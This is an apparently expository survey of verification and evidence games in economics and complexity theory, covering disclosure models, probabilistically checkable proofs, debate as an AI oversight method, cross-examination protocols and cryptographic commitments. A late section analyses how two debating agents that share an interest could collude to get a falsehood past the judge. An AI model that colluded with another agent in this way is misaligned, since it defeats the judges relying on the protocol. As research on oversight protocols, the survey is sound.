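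The receiver can also always keep her probability of error to at most 1/3. Suppose a share δ of speakers have good cases. If she rejects everyone, she is wrong with probability δ. If she checks one of the two aspects of each claim at random and accepts when it is true, she is wrong with probability at most (1 − δ)/2, because a false claim is false in at least one aspect. Rejecting everyone therefore meets the 1/3 bound when δ ≤ 1/3, and checking at random meets it when δ ≥ 1/3.

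Checking at random helps most when a single aspect is weak evidence by itself. Suppose a lawyer claims that two testimonies contradict each other. Each testimony has ten possible values, and all 100 combinations are equally likely. If the testimonies actually agree, he has to misstate one of them. A judge who checks one at random catches him half the time, so she errs in 5% of cases. If he can predict which testimony she will check, he tells the truth about that one and lies about the other, so her best rule errs in 9% of cases.

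As the 2006 paper points out, a listener who doesn't randomise over what to check might as well let the speaker pick. The value of picking for herself is therefore the value of being unpredictable, which varies from case to case:

| What the listener wants to know | Lowest error if the speaker picks | Lowest error if the listener picks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether two numbers between 0 and 1 add up to at least 1 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
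| Whether at least two of three yes-or-no facts hold | 4/16 | 3/16 |
| Whether two testimonies with ten possible values differ | 9/100 | 5/100 |

A single check sometimes doesn't help the judge. If the lawyer claims instead that the two testimonies agree, he is right in ten combinations and wrong in 90. In each of the 90, he can report one testimony correctly and say the other matches it, so a random check would miss the lie half the time. The judge does best to reject every such claim, which makes her wrong in 10% of cases.

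### Who owns the evidence

Ben-Porath and colleagues say that verification reverses the property rights over evidence. In a disclosure game, the sender owns the evidence, so the receiver can reward him for showing it but can't take it. In a verification model, she can get it without his consent. Economists then have to assume that checking is costly or limited, since otherwise she would check everything. Townsend (1979) began this line of work with a principal who could verify an agent's wealth at a cost. Glazer and Rubinstein's listener can check for free, but she can check only one claim.

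The official with one job slot to give away, whom the last section described, owns the evidence in this sense. Besides the threshold for checking, v*, her best scheme has a favourite department, which gets the slot without any check if no other department claims a need above v*. The threshold solves

E[v] = E[max{v, v*}] − c

where v is the favourite's need and c is the cost of a check. If needs are spread evenly between 1 and 11 and a check costs 1.25, the threshold is 6.

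Now suppose she can't check anything, and each department may or may not hold proof of its need, as in Dye's model. Ben-Porath and colleagues report that her best scheme again has a favourite and a threshold, which is now the favourite's Dye cutoff. When she could check, she had to pay money for the evidence. Now she has to reward departments that come forward with proof, so she sometimes gives the slot to a less needy one. The schemes look alike because this loss enters the mathematics in much the same way as the price of checking.

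### A random request backed by a fine

Glazer and Rubinstein were the first to notice that a random request can bring all of a sender's evidence to bear when he can show only one piece of it. Ben-Porath and colleagues illustrate this with three types:

M(t₁) = {m₁}, M(t₂) = {m₂}, M(t₃) = {m₁, m₂}

The receiver wants to pay t₃ one dollar and the others nothing. If t₃ picks what to show, one of the other types can show the same thing. If she always asks for m₁, t₁ can supply it. So she first asks the sender for his type. If he says t₃, she tosses a fair coin to decide whether to ask for m₁ or m₂. He gets $1 if he produces the message she asked for and pays a $10 fine if he doesn't.

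A sender of type t₃ can meet either request, so he gets $1 for certain. A sender of type t₁ or t₂ who claims to be t₃ can meet it only half of the time, and he expects

0.5 × $1 − 0.5 × $10 = −$4.50

A sender who lacks one of the two messages gets nothing if he tells the truth, but that is better than claiming to have both and risking being caught. Only a sender who has both will make the claim, so the receiver needs to see only one message to learn that he has both.

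Any fine above $1 would be enough here. With no fine, a lie is worth 50 cents and the truth is worth nothing, so t₁ and t₂ both lie. Glazer and Rubinstein's listener can't impose fines, which is why she can't eliminate her mistakes. Ben-Porath and colleagues remark that large fines are unnatural in many settings, even if nobody has to pay them. They also note that the receiver doesn't need random requests when evidence is normal.

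### When losing the job is punishment enough

Carroll and Egorov (2019), in *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification*, asked when one random check can reveal everything about a sender if the receiver has no control over payoffs. The receiver commits to a way of checking. The sender's payoff V(x, y) then depends only on her final beliefs about his two skills, x and y.

In the first example, an IT firm can give a programmer either a maths test or a coding test. Each skill is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the programmer wants the firm to think the sum of his two skills is high. If the firm picks the test in advance, it learns one skill and nothing about the other. If he picks, he takes the test he is better at, so the firm also learns that his other skill is lower. A score of x then gives an estimated total of 1.5x.

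But the firm can learn both skills exactly. It asks the candidate to report the share of maths in his total skill, p = x/(x + y), and sets the maths test with probability p and the coding test otherwise. A candidate with 0.6 in maths and 0.2 in coding reports 0.75. If he then scores 0.6 in maths, the firm works out that his coding skill is a third of that, or 0.2. If he reports 0.5 instead, the firm thinks his total is 1.2 after a maths test and 0.4 after a coding test. The two tests are equally likely, so the average is 0.8, his true total. Carroll and Egorov show that no other report gives him a higher average than the truth. This lie doesn't lower his average either, so he is indifferent between telling it and being honest.

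Whether this works for other jobs depends on how the skills combine. To see why, suppose each skill is either present (1) or absent (0), and the firm won't hire anyone who fails to show a skill he claimed. V is submodular if a second skill adds no more to a candidate who already has one than to a candidate who has none:

V(1,1) − V(1,0) ≤ V(0,1) − V(0,0)

V is strictly supermodular if the inequality runs strictly the other way, so that each skill is worth more alongside the other.

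Suppose a firm is looking for two skills. A candidate with one skill earns $40,000, a candidate with neither earns nothing, and the firm tests one skill at random when someone claims both.

- If both skills together earn $60,000, V is submodular. A candidate with one skill who claims both gets through half of the time, so he expects $30,000, and he does better to admit the truth and take $40,000.
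- If both skills together earn $100,000, V is supermodular. The same lie is now worth $50,000, which is more than he would get by being honest.

Changing the testing probabilities can't fix the second case. If the firm tests maths with probability q, a liar who knows only maths expects $100,000 × q and a liar who knows only coding expects $100,000 × (1 − q). These add up to $100,000, so at least one is above $40,000. Carroll and Egorov prove that, in general, full learning is possible whenever V is submodular and impossible whenever it is strictly supermodular. The programmer's simple sum lies on the boundary between the two.

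A candidate who fails the test loses what he would have earned by being honest, and this loss replaces the fine. It also explains the trouble with Ann, Bob and Carl. Their employer hires only people who did well in both jobs, so Bob and Carl can lie without risk because they would earn nothing by being honest.

### A buyer who has not promised what to check

Carroll and Egorov assume that the receiver has to keep to her testing rule after she hears the report. *Checking Cheap Talk* (Ball and Gao 2025, revised March 2026) drops that assumption. In its model, a buyer faces a fixed price and a product whose attributes are each good or bad. The seller sends a cheap-talk message, and the buyer checks one attribute of her choice before deciding whether to buy. The message can matter because it may influence which attribute she checks.

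In what Ball and Gao call a top-k equilibrium, the seller names his k best attributes without saying how good they are or which is the best. The buyer checks one of the k at random and buys if it is good. Their conditions give the following figures for a product with three attributes, each good with probability one half, whose value is the number of good ones:

| What the seller does | Prices at which this is an equilibrium | Chance of a sale |
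| --- | --- | --- |
| Names his best attribute | 0 to 1.33 | 87.5% |
| Names his two best attributes | 0.60 to 1.67 | 68.75% |
| Says nothing useful, and the buyer checks any attribute | 1 to 2 | 50% |

The upper limits in the first two rows arise because the buyer can check an attribute the seller didn't name. At a price of 1.5, the seller would like her to check his best attribute, but once he names it, she would rather check one of the other two. If one of those is good, his best must be good too, and the product is worth at least 2. Her average gain is 0.28 if she checks one of the other two and 0.19 if she follows his suggestion, so the equilibrium fails. If he names two attributes instead, she is content to check one of them.

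Most of the benefit from talking goes to the seller. At a price of 1.33, naming his best attribute raises his chance of a sale from 50% to 87.5% but leaves the buyer's average gain at 0.33. Ball and Gao prove that the seller can gain from talking only if he prefers one of these top-k equilibria to saying nothing. They also show that, in any equilibrium, the chance of a sale can rise at most in proportion to the number of good attributes. If it rose faster, sellers with fewer good attributes would copy the messages of sellers with more and risk failing the check.

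### Laboratory tests of who should pick

Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2023), in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, tested Glazer and Rubinstein's two arrangements in the laboratory. A sender sees two numbers from 1 to 9, with all 81 pairs equally likely, and sends the receiver a claim about both. The pair is good if it adds up to at least 11 in one version of the game and at least 9 in another. The sender earns a point if the receiver accepts, and the receiver earns a point if she accepts a good pair or rejects a bad one. There were three treatments: a baseline in which she sees neither number, "Receiver Verifies", in which she picks one number to see, and "Sender Reveals", in which he picks the number she sees.

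When the bar is 11, a receiver without evidence should reject everyone, and she is right for 45 of the 81 pairs, or 56%. With evidence, her best equilibrium strategy is to accept when she sees a 7 or higher, with the sender directing her to his higher number. She is then right for 66 pairs, or 81%, whoever picks which number she sees.

The worst equilibria differ, however. A receiver who picks which number to check can always ignore the claim and accept if the number she checks is at least 6, which makes her right 75% of the time. If the sender picks, there is an equilibrium in which the receiver does no better than in the baseline. In theory, then, control over the check guarantees the receiver at least 75% accuracy but doesn't improve her best equilibrium result.

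In an earlier version of the paper, Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2018) had expected receivers to do better when the sender picked, because the good equilibrium is simpler there. The sender shows his higher number, and the receiver knows it. If she picks, it isn't obvious that she should check the higher claim. Suppose the claim is (7, 4) and senders with bad pairs exaggerate just enough to reach 11. Senders with (7, 1), (7, 2) or (7, 3) would then also claim (7, 4), so a receiver who confirmed the 7 would still face a bad pair three times out of four. The good equilibrium requires liars to vary their exaggerations, for example by turning (7, 3) into (7, 6) and (7, 2) into (7, 5).

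When senders picked which number to show, they almost always showed the higher one, and receivers decided mainly by how high it was. When receivers picked which claim to check, they checked the lower one about a third of the time and decided mainly by whether the number matched the claim. Receivers earned significantly more in both treatments than in the baseline, and their earnings didn't differ significantly between the two treatments. Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2020) report that receivers earned less than the theoretical best in both.

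Senders were also more honest than theory predicts. In the baseline, some senders with bad pairs admitted it, although they had nothing to gain. A receiver who believed every such admission would have earned more than the equilibrium payoff, but receivers didn't respond consistently enough to do so. In "Receiver Verifies", a nearly optimal response to the senders' actual behaviour was to check the higher claim and accept if the sender claimed a good pair, the checked number matched the claim and it was high enough.

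These results suggest that a receiver loses little by letting the sender pick which claim to check, at least in a game this simple. They don't measure deterrence, because a sender caught lying faced no penalty beyond rejection.

### One false line in a hundred

A verifier that reads only a few entries of a long witness can easily miss a single wrong one. If one of 100 entries is wrong, checking one at random catches it 1% of the time.

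An economist would repair this with a penalty. If the sender gains 1 when the list gets through and pays F when the check finds the error, cheating is worth

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × F

which is positive unless F is at least 99. For a list of a million entries with one error, the fine would have to be at least 999,999 times the gain, and few senders could pay it. The fine would also fall on anyone who had made an honest slip. (An opponent who knows where the error is could point to it instead, which is the subject of the next section.)

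Complexity theorists fix this problem by changing how the prover writes the proof. In a probabilistically checkable proof, the prover encodes the witness in a longer, highly redundant form. A single error in the original then affects a large share of the encoding, so a verifier that reads a few random places will probably detect it.

In a simple version, the witness is a string of zeros and ones that must meet 100 conditions, each specifying the parity (even or odd) of the number of ones in certain positions. If the string violates exactly one condition, a verifier who tests one at random finds the violation 1% of the time. But the verifier can instead toss a coin for each condition and add together those that come up heads, which gives a single combined parity condition. The string fails this condition exactly when the sum includes the violated one, so the verifier finds the violation half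 of the time.

The test requires the parity of a large, unpredictable selection of positions, so the prover writes out a table in advance with the parity of every possible selection, and the verifier looks up the entry it needs. A dishonest prover might fill the table with values that don't fit any string. To detect this, the verifier picks two selections, A and B, at random and forms a third, C, from the positions in exactly one of them. It then checks that the entry for C is even if the entries for A and B agree and odd if they differ, as in any honest table. If a table differs from every honest table in at least a fraction δ of its entries, this check exposes it with probability at least δ.

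A computer can solve parity conditions without a prover, so the example only illustrates the mechanism. For satisfiability, the conditions also involve products of entries, and the prover adds a second table for those. These tables are too long to be practical, since the first alone has 2ⁿ entries for a string of length n. Since the early 1990s, complexity theorists have known polynomial-length encodings that work for every problem in NP. The verifier reads a fixed number of positions however long the encoded proof is. If the claim is false, the verifier rejects with probability at least one half, and repeating the test reduces the error. The prover has to write down the whole proof before the verifier picks the positions, because otherwise he could adapt each answer to the question.

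Encoding works because the entries of a witness have to be consistent with one another. Fishman and Hagerty's five attributes can take any combination of good and bad, so a seller who lies about one of them can encode his false list correctly, and the table will pass every test. The buyer still has to look at the product itself, and if she examines one attribute at random, she catches the lie one time in five.

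A fine can deter this seller because it requires only that one check of the product. But the buyer has to know what the lie is worth to the seller and how much the seller can afford to lose. In the three-type example, the $10 fine deters a liar who stands to gain $1. If passing as t₃ were worth $20 to him, he would expect to make $5 by lying, and if he had no money to pay the fine, he would lie for any gain. The verifier of an encoded proof doesn't need this information, because soundness covers every prover. A prover with more to gain or less to lose is no more likely to get a false claim accepted.

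## Two opposed lawyers, one refutation and the debate game

A seller who lies about one attribute in five will usually pass a single random check. But a rival who knows which attribute the seller lied about can tell the buyer to check it. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines the common belief that such competition brings out all the relevant facts.

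They found that the effect of competition depends on the decision-maker. If she reasons well and knows what the parties want, she may not need competition, because she can draw the right conclusion from one seller's silence. If she is naive or badly informed, competition is generally not enough, though it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed or if she is trying to advance the parties' welfare.

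The naive buyer in the unravelling example pays 2.5 when the seller is silent, so she overpays for qualities 1 and 2. A rival who can also prove the quality and wants a low price would prove it whenever it is 1 or 2, so the buyer would always see proof and never have to interpret silence. If the second party were instead the seller's business partner, who also wants a high price, neither would prove a quality of 1 or 2, and the buyer would still overpay.

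### One exhibit against one claim

In Milgrom and Roberts' model, the parties can prove any true fact. In *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, Lipman and Seppi (1995) found that surprisingly little proof is needed when the decision-maker knows only that the speakers' preferences conflict. Ben-Porath and colleagues give an example based on Lipman and Seppi's.

Lawyer 2's client has harmed lawyer 1's client. Both lawyers know the damages, but the judge doesn't. Suppose the damages are a whole number of millions of dollars from 0 to 5, and the true figure is 3. Lawyer 1 wants a high ruling and lawyer 2 wants a low one. Only lawyer 2 has evidence. For each false figure, he has an exhibit that proves only that the damages are not that figure. He has time to show only one exhibit.

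Lawyer 1 names a figure. Lawyer 2 hears it, shows an exhibit and names his own figure. The judge accepts lawyer 1's figure unless the exhibit rules it out, in which case she accepts lawyer 2's.

| Lawyer 1 claims | Lawyer 2's best reply | Ruling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | Rules out 5 and names 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Rules out 4 and names 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Has no exhibit against 3 | 3 |
| 1 or 2 | Rules it out and names 0 | 0 |
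| 0 | Lets it stand | 0 |

Claiming 5 therefore costs lawyer 1's client $3 million compared with telling the truth. Lawyer 2 would like to refute a claim of 3, but the exhibit he would need doesn't exist.

On his own, lawyer 2 could tell the judge very little. He would rule out 5 whenever he could, which leaves five possible figures, and if all were equally likely, the judge would put the damages at 2. If lawyer 1 speaks first, the judge learns the exact figure, even though lawyer 1 has no evidence.

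The judge can apply her rule without knowing what either lawyer wants. If lawyer 1 wanted a low ruling and lawyer 2 a high one, lawyer 1 would expect a claim of 0 to end in a ruling of 5, so he would again say 3. The judge also doesn't need to know that damages can't exceed 5, because lawyer 2 will pick the figure that hurts his opponent. A skeptical buyer facing a single seller, however, has to know both what the seller wants and what the seller could have shown.

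The judge also doesn't have to commit to the rule in advance. In equilibrium lawyer 1 is honest, so the judge doesn't expect a refuted claim. If one occurs, she can believe lawyer 2's figure without contradicting anything she has seen.

The order of speaking matters, a question Lipman and Seppi had already taken up in an earlier version of their paper, *Partial Provability in Communication Games* (1992). Suppose the truth is 0 and both lawyers speak at once. Lawyer 1 can pick a figure from 1 to 5 at random, so lawyer 2 has to guess which exhibit to show and is right one time in five. Even if he always rules out 5, the ruling averages 2, whereas an honest claim by lawyer 1 would have led to a ruling of 0. One exhibit is enough only if lawyer 2 can choose it after hearing the claim.

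### A reply to every move

Complexity theorists describe this kind of exchange with the phrases "there is" and "for every". An NP claim takes one move, since it holds if there is a witness that the verifier accepts. With an opponent, there are two moves, and Alice can win if there is a move for her such that, for every reply by Bob, the verifier sides with her. Longer games keep alternating between the two phrases, so Alice needs a good answer to each of Bob's replies, then to each of his replies to that answer, and so on.

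*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) uses the example of choosing a holiday. The judge can't consider every place in the world, but suppose she can compare any two. Alice names a place and Bob tries to name a better one, so Alice can be sure of winning only if she names the best. If Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, the judge may prefer Bali because she has forgotten that she needs a passport. Alice can then point out that the passport won't arrive in time, and Bob can answer that the fast service takes only two weeks.

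Write q for the question, H for the judge's test, ∃ for "there is" and ∀ for "for every". The answer to q is yes exactly when

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

where Alice picks x₀, x₂ and so on, and Bob picks the others.

PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with polynomial memory, however long it takes. Because the computer can reuse its memory, it may run for exponentially many steps. Take the problem of working out who wins a game, for example. A game of 100 yes-or-no moves has 2¹⁰⁰ possible lines of play, far too many to store at once, but a computer can go through them one at a time, keeping only the current line and a few notes in memory.

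In 1981, Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer showed that PSPACE corresponds exactly to two-player games in which both players see everything and play lasts a polynomial number of moves. *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes* (Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor, 1995) cites this result.

To see how a game can capture a long computation, suppose Alice claims that a machine with a small memory reaches "yes" after 2²⁰ steps, about a million. She states what the memory contains at the halfway point. Bob says which half is wrong, Alice states the midpoint of that half, and so on. After 20 rounds, only a single step is left in dispute, and the verifier can check it. (Engineers settle disputes over outsourced computation in a similar way.)

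### The debate game

Irving and colleagues proposed training AI systems on a game of this kind. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a judge decides who wins. Each agent tries to maximise its chance of winning, and whatever one gains the other loses, so the game is zero-sum.

They prove that for any yes-or-no problem in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge and a polynomial number of turns so that optimal play gives the right answer. The proof takes the alternating formula for the problem and replaces H with the judge.

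Their example is counting primes, which works well at a small scale. The six primes below 16 are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice says there are seven.

1. She has to split her total between the two halves of the range. She says four below 8, which is true, and three from 8 to 15. Bob points to the upper half.
2. She says one from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob points to 12 to 15.
3. She says one in 12 and 13, and one in 14 and 15. Bob points to 14 and 15.
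4. She says 14 is not prime and 15 is. Bob points to 15, and the judge finds that it is 3 × 5.

Alice could have split her totals differently, but a wrong total always has at least one wrong part. The judge only has to add up the parts and test one number. Each doubling of the range adds one round, so a range of all the numbers below 2¹⁰⁰ takes 100 rounds.

A debate can be short because it follows only one line of argument through the tree of possible arguments. That line is evidence about the whole tree only if both players are good enough to pick their best moves. Irving and colleagues base the proposal on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and they regard whether this holds in any given setting as an empirical question. They call the complexity results analogies and don't expect practical learning algorithms to reach all of PSPACE.

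### Private conversations with each side

So far, Alice and Bob have both heard everything that was said. In a refereed game, the verifier can also talk to each prover in private. A prover who doesn't know what the verifier has asked his opponent can't fit his answers to the opponent's.

Gutoski's *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers* (2010) credits Feige and Kilian's *Making Games Short* (1997) with the proof that these games can decide every problem solvable in exponential time, given many rounds of private messages. Feige and Kilian also proved that a verifier who privately asks each prover one question and hears one answer can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE, so one private exchange is as powerful as a polynomial number of public ones. Gutoski lists the power of the games in between, with a fixed number of turns of three or more, as an open problem.

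The larger result depends on the verifier's secrets. According to the *Class Description* of refereed games in the Complexity Zoo, an online catalogue, a verifier whose coin tosses are public is limited to PSPACE, even with many rounds. The basic debate game of Irving and colleagues has no private channel, so it is also limited to PSPACE.

In the lawyers' example, privacy would hurt the judge if it kept lawyer 2 from hearing the claim, because lawyer 2 wouldn't know which exhibit to show. But a verifier with private channels can still pass messages on, so it never has to do worse than in a public game.

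### Cross-examination

The judge in the prime-counting debate follows the whole argument. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) asked how little of a debate a judge has to read. They define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits, of the input and transcript combined, that a verifier must read to reach the correct answer when the honest side plays well. The provers see the input x, but the verifier must use a query for each bit of x it reads.

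The protocol is cross-examination, in which one party writes out all its steps, the other points to one, and the verifier checks only that step. The steps here are the gates of a circuit, each of which combines two bits into one by AND or OR. Everyone knows the circuit. Alice argues that its output is 0 and Bob that it is 1. A small circuit with four gates and five input bits shows how this works:

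| Gate | Rule | True value if the input is 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | x₁ AND x₂ | 1 |
| 2 | x₃ AND x₄ | 0 |
| 3 | gate 1 OR gate 2 | 1 |
| 4 (output) | gate 3 AND x₅ | 1 |

The true output is 1, so Alice has to lie. She writes a value for every gate. If she writes 0 for all four, gates 2, 3 and 4 follow from the inputs she wrote, but gate 1 doesn't, because x₁ and x₂ are both 1. If she writes the correct value for gate 1 and 0 for gates 3 and 4, gate 3 doesn't follow from its inputs. If she writes every value correctly, the output is 1, and Bob wins by pointing to it.

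Her problem is the same in any circuit. If we go through the gates in order, the first wrong value we reach has only correct inputs, so it breaks that gate's rule. If the output really is 0, Alice can write the correct values, and Bob has no faulty gate to name.

The verifier reads Bob's message, which gives the number of a gate, and then looks up Alice's value for that gate and the gate's two inputs. For a circuit with s gates, the total is

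log₂(s) + 3 bits

The total is 5 bits for a circuit with four gates, 13 for one with 1,024 and 23 for one with 1,048,576. The check itself takes three of these bits however large the circuit is, and the rest are Bob's directions.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give another protocol, closer to the alternating games, in which Alice and Bob start at the output and walk down to the input. In the small circuit, Alice claims that gate 4 is 0, so she has to name one of its inputs that is 0, and she names gate 3. That gate is an OR, so Bob can refute her by naming an input that is 1, and he names gate 1. Now Alice has to find a 0 among x₁ and x₂. Both are 1, so the verifier reads a 1 whichever she names, and Bob wins.

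This walk uses one bit for each level of the circuit plus one for the input bit, for a total of 4 here, one fewer than cross-examination. But for a circuit with a million gates arranged in 1,000 levels, it would use 1,001 bits, compared with 23 for cross-examination.

### What O(log n) queries can decide

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' main theorem is that debates with O(log n) queries (at most a fixed multiple of log n for an input of n bits) decide exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly. The suffix "/poly" means that the machine also gets a hint of polynomial length, which may depend on the input's length but not its contents.

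One half of the proof starts from a debate that solves a PSPACE problem with a polynomial-time judge. The judge may need many queries to read that debate, so after it ends, Alice writes out the judge's whole calculation, gate by gate, and Bob points to one faulty gate. If the calculation has n³ gates and n is 1,000, the verifier reads 33 bits.

For the other half, suppose a verifier makes only a·log₂(n) queries for some fixed a. Each answer is 0 or 1, so it can send the verifier to one of two places next. Over all possible debates, the verifier therefore looks at fewer than nᵃ places. The provers can skip any round the verifier would never read, which leaves a debate of polynomial length. The hint is then a table listing where the verifier looks next.

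The same counting gives a lower limit. If the answer can depend on any of the n input bits, the verifier must be able to reach all of them, which takes at least log₂(n) queries. Randomness hardly helps, as a random verifier with an error of at most 1/3 still needs log₂(n) − 3. (The encoded proofs for NP manage with a fixed number of looks, but there the verifier already knows the whole input.)

Brown-Cohen and colleagues are too optimistic when they say that about 20 queries are enough for an input of a million bits, however complex the problem is. Any problem that depends on every bit needs at least 20, and their own protocol needs 43 if the judge's calculation has n² gates, which is a trillion here. Alice would also have to write out a trillion values, which the query count doesn't include. They assume debaters with unlimited computing power and leave open whether debates between real language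 models would scale the same way.

No one knows whether any problem that a computer can solve quickly needs even log₂(n) + 6 queries. A proof that one does would imply that every circuit for that problem has at least 8n gates. The best lower bound that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite for an explicit problem is about 5n, and complexity theorists have found such bounds very hard to improve.

### An exhibit and a pointer

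Lawyer 2 and Bob both win by attacking one claim, but only lawyer 2 has hard evidence. The exhibit against 5 exists only if the damages are not 5, so it proves to anyone who sees it that the damages are not 5. Bob can write "gate 3" whatever Alice has written and whatever the input is, so his message is cheap talk by the economists' definition. It becomes a refutation when the verifier reads the three bits at gate 3 and applies a rule that everyone knows.

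The two models therefore need different guarantees. Lawyer 2 must hold an exhibit against every false figure that lawyer 1 might name. If the truth is 3 and lawyer 2 has no exhibit against 4, lawyer 1 claims 4 and the judge believes him. Lipman and Seppi's approach takes the exhibits as given, and a judge who has never seen an exhibit cannot tell that it is missing.

In a circuit, Alice's lie itself creates the fault that Bob needs, because the output follows from the input by fixed rules. But the verifier must be able to read the true input and the values that Alice actually wrote. Suppose it had to take her word for x₁ in the small circuit. She could say that x₁ is 0, and then every gate would follow correctly from its inputs. Irving and colleagues make the same point with a coin flip that nobody reveals, which two agents can't usefully debate. (In their pixel experiment, the agents could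 choose which pixels to show but couldn't alter them.)

Neither refutation proves that the winner is right. In the lawyers' example, the exhibit only rules out lawyer 1's figure, and the judge then accepts whatever figure lawyer 2 names. Suppose the truth is 3 and lawyer 1 mistakenly but honestly claims 4. Lawyer 2 uses the exhibit to rule out 4 and names 0, so the judge rules 0. The judge would have come closer to the truth by ignoring the exhibit.

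Bob can also win when he is wrong. If the output is 0 but Alice makes a mistake at one gate in a million, he can point to that gate, and the verifier will output 1. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers only an honest prover who makes no mistakes. A debate verdict is therefore reliable only if the side with the truth had an advocate able to defend it. A witness in an NP proof doesn't depend on the skill of whoever supplies it. If 83 divides 8051, then 8051 is composite, however carelessly the factor was found.

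### When the two sides want the same answer

A lie fails in these games because somebody gains by exposing it. In the lawyers' example, we can work out exactly how opposed the lawyers must be for the judge's rule to work. If lawyer 1 names a false figure, lawyer 2 lets it stand if it is his own favourite, and otherwise refutes it and names his favourite. Either way, the ruling is lawyer 2's favourite, so lawyer 1 is choosing between that figure and the truth.

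The judge doesn't need the lawyers to be completely opposed. If the truth is 3 and lawyer 2's favourite is 2, lawyer 1 still prefers to tell the truth. But if the truth is 1, both lawyers prefer 2 to the truth, so lawyer 1 lies and the judge rules 2. Both sides may even want 5 if an insurer who isn't in court will pay the damages and lawyer 2's client has been promised a share. Lawyer 1 then claims 5, lawyer 2 withholds the exhibit, and the judge rules 5.

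The same thing happens in cross-examination. The verifier rules for Alice unless Bob points to a fault, so if he keeps quiet or names a correct gate, she wins even though her first value may be false. The limit of 23 bits for a million gates does not prevent this.

In a strictly zero-sum game, the two sides have nothing to gain from such a deal. If the damages pass from one client to the other, a false ruling can't leave both better off, even with a secret payment between them. Irving and colleagues use this reasoning for agents that remember earlier debates, and conclude that trading favours from one debate to the next doesn't change optimal play. But this conclusion depends on the game being zero-sum, and it isn't if both agents care more about getting a particular falsehood accepted than about winning, whatever scoring rule the judge uses.

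An economist can still say something about a judge who suspects collusion. Suppose all six damage figures are equally likely, and the lawyers collude one time in ten, whatever the truth is. When they collude, they agree on 5. An uncontested claim of 5 then comes from an honest lawyer with probability 0.9 × 1/6 = 0.15 and from colluding ones with probability 0.1. The average damages are 5 in the honest cases and 2.5 in the others, so her best estimate is

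(0.15 × 5 + 0.1 × 2.5) / 0.25 = 4

She would award 4, which shortchanges a client who lost 5. To do this she has to know how common collusion is, which she didn't need to know while the lawyers' interests were opposed. The theorem about cross-examination assumes that the honest side always plays to win, so it assigns no probability to a claim that Bob fails to contest.

Collusion can also take the form of a veto. Ben-Porath and colleagues describe a model by Onuchic and Ramos (2025) in which one piece of evidence proves two people's types and either person can block its disclosure. Each wants the receiver to think highly of him, so in one equilibrium they disclose only if both gain. If the two types are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, both must be above 0.38 for disclosure, and the receiver sees the evidence only 38% of the time. If each could prove his own type alone, unravelling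 would reveal both types.

Payments can sometimes replace opposed interests. Chen, McCauley and Singh (2017), in *Non-Cooperative Rational Interactive Proofs*, object that refereed games assume at least one prover always tells the truth. They design payments for two provers who care only about their own money. In their example, the verifier wants to know whether three colours are enough to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points match.

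The first prover earns $1 for saying "no". If he says "yes", he must supply a colouring, and the verifier asks a second prover whether it is valid. If the second prover approves it, he earns $1 and the first prover earns $2. If he claims that the two ends of a particular link have the same colour, the verifier checks those two points. The second prover earns $2 if the claim is correct, and the first prover earns nothing. If the claim is false, the second prover earns nothing and the first prover earns $2. The second prover therefore approves good colourings and reports bad ones, and the first prover, expecting this, tells the truth.

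The scheme works only if the provers don't share their earnings. If no colouring exists, the first prover earns $1 for an honest "no", but the two earn $3 in total if he gives a bad colouring and the second approves it, so a company that owned both would have them lie.

Complexity theorists can handle provers with a common goal by keeping them apart. In a multi-prover interactive proof, all the provers want the verifier to accept. They may agree on a strategy beforehand, but they can't communicate once the questions start, so the verifier can check their answers against each other. As Gutoski recounts, two such provers can convince the verifier of any true claim in NEXP, the class of problems whose witnesses may be exponentially long, and as long as they stay separated, it will still reject false claims with high probability.

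## Cryptographic proofs about signed records

In the model of the two lawyers, nobody can fake an exhibit, by assumption. Cryptographers can make messages that are almost impossible to fake, provided that someone trustworthy has first vouched for the data.

Suppose a landlord wants a tenant with at least $5,000 in the bank. An applicant has $7,300 but would rather not reveal the exact balance.

### Signatures and sealed values

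To make digital signatures, a bank creates two linked numbers, a secret key and a public key. It uses the secret key to compute a signature for each record, and anyone can use the public key to test whether a signature fits a record. If the applicant changes 7,300 to 9,300, the old signature no longer fits, and he can't compute a new one without the secret key. To save work, signers usually sign a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the record. In *zk-agreements* (Liu and Green, 2025), a buyer and a seller sign the hash of their contract, which binds both to the same terms.

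A signed balance is hard evidence because only a customer whose bank recorded 7,300 can show a valid signature on that figure and his name. But he can show only the exact balance or nothing, which is written E(t) = {{t}, T} in the notation for evidence. He can't prove that he has "at least 5,000" without revealing the exact balance.

To do so, he needs a commitment, which is a sealed value that the receiver can't read and the sender can't change later. In *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure*, Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2026) seal one binary digit at a time. Everyone knows a large prime q and two numbers g and h. To seal a 0, the sender draws a secret random exponent ρ and publishes the remainder of g^ρ after division by q. To seal a 1, he publishes the remainder of h^ρ instead. He opens the commitment by revealing the digit and ρ.

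Suppose q = 23, g = 2 and h = 3, and the sender publishes 9. He may have sealed a 0, since 2⁵ = 32 leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 23, or a 1, since 3² = 9. Both digits lead to 9 equally often, so no amount of computing power would let the receiver tell which he sealed. To open the 9 both ways, the sender would need both exponents, and from them he could work out which power of 2 leaves a remainder of 3 (the eighth, since 2⁸ = 256 = 11 × 23 + 3). Anyone can find that power by trial and error when q is 23, but nobody knows a feasible way to find it on an ordinary computer when q has many hundreds of digits.

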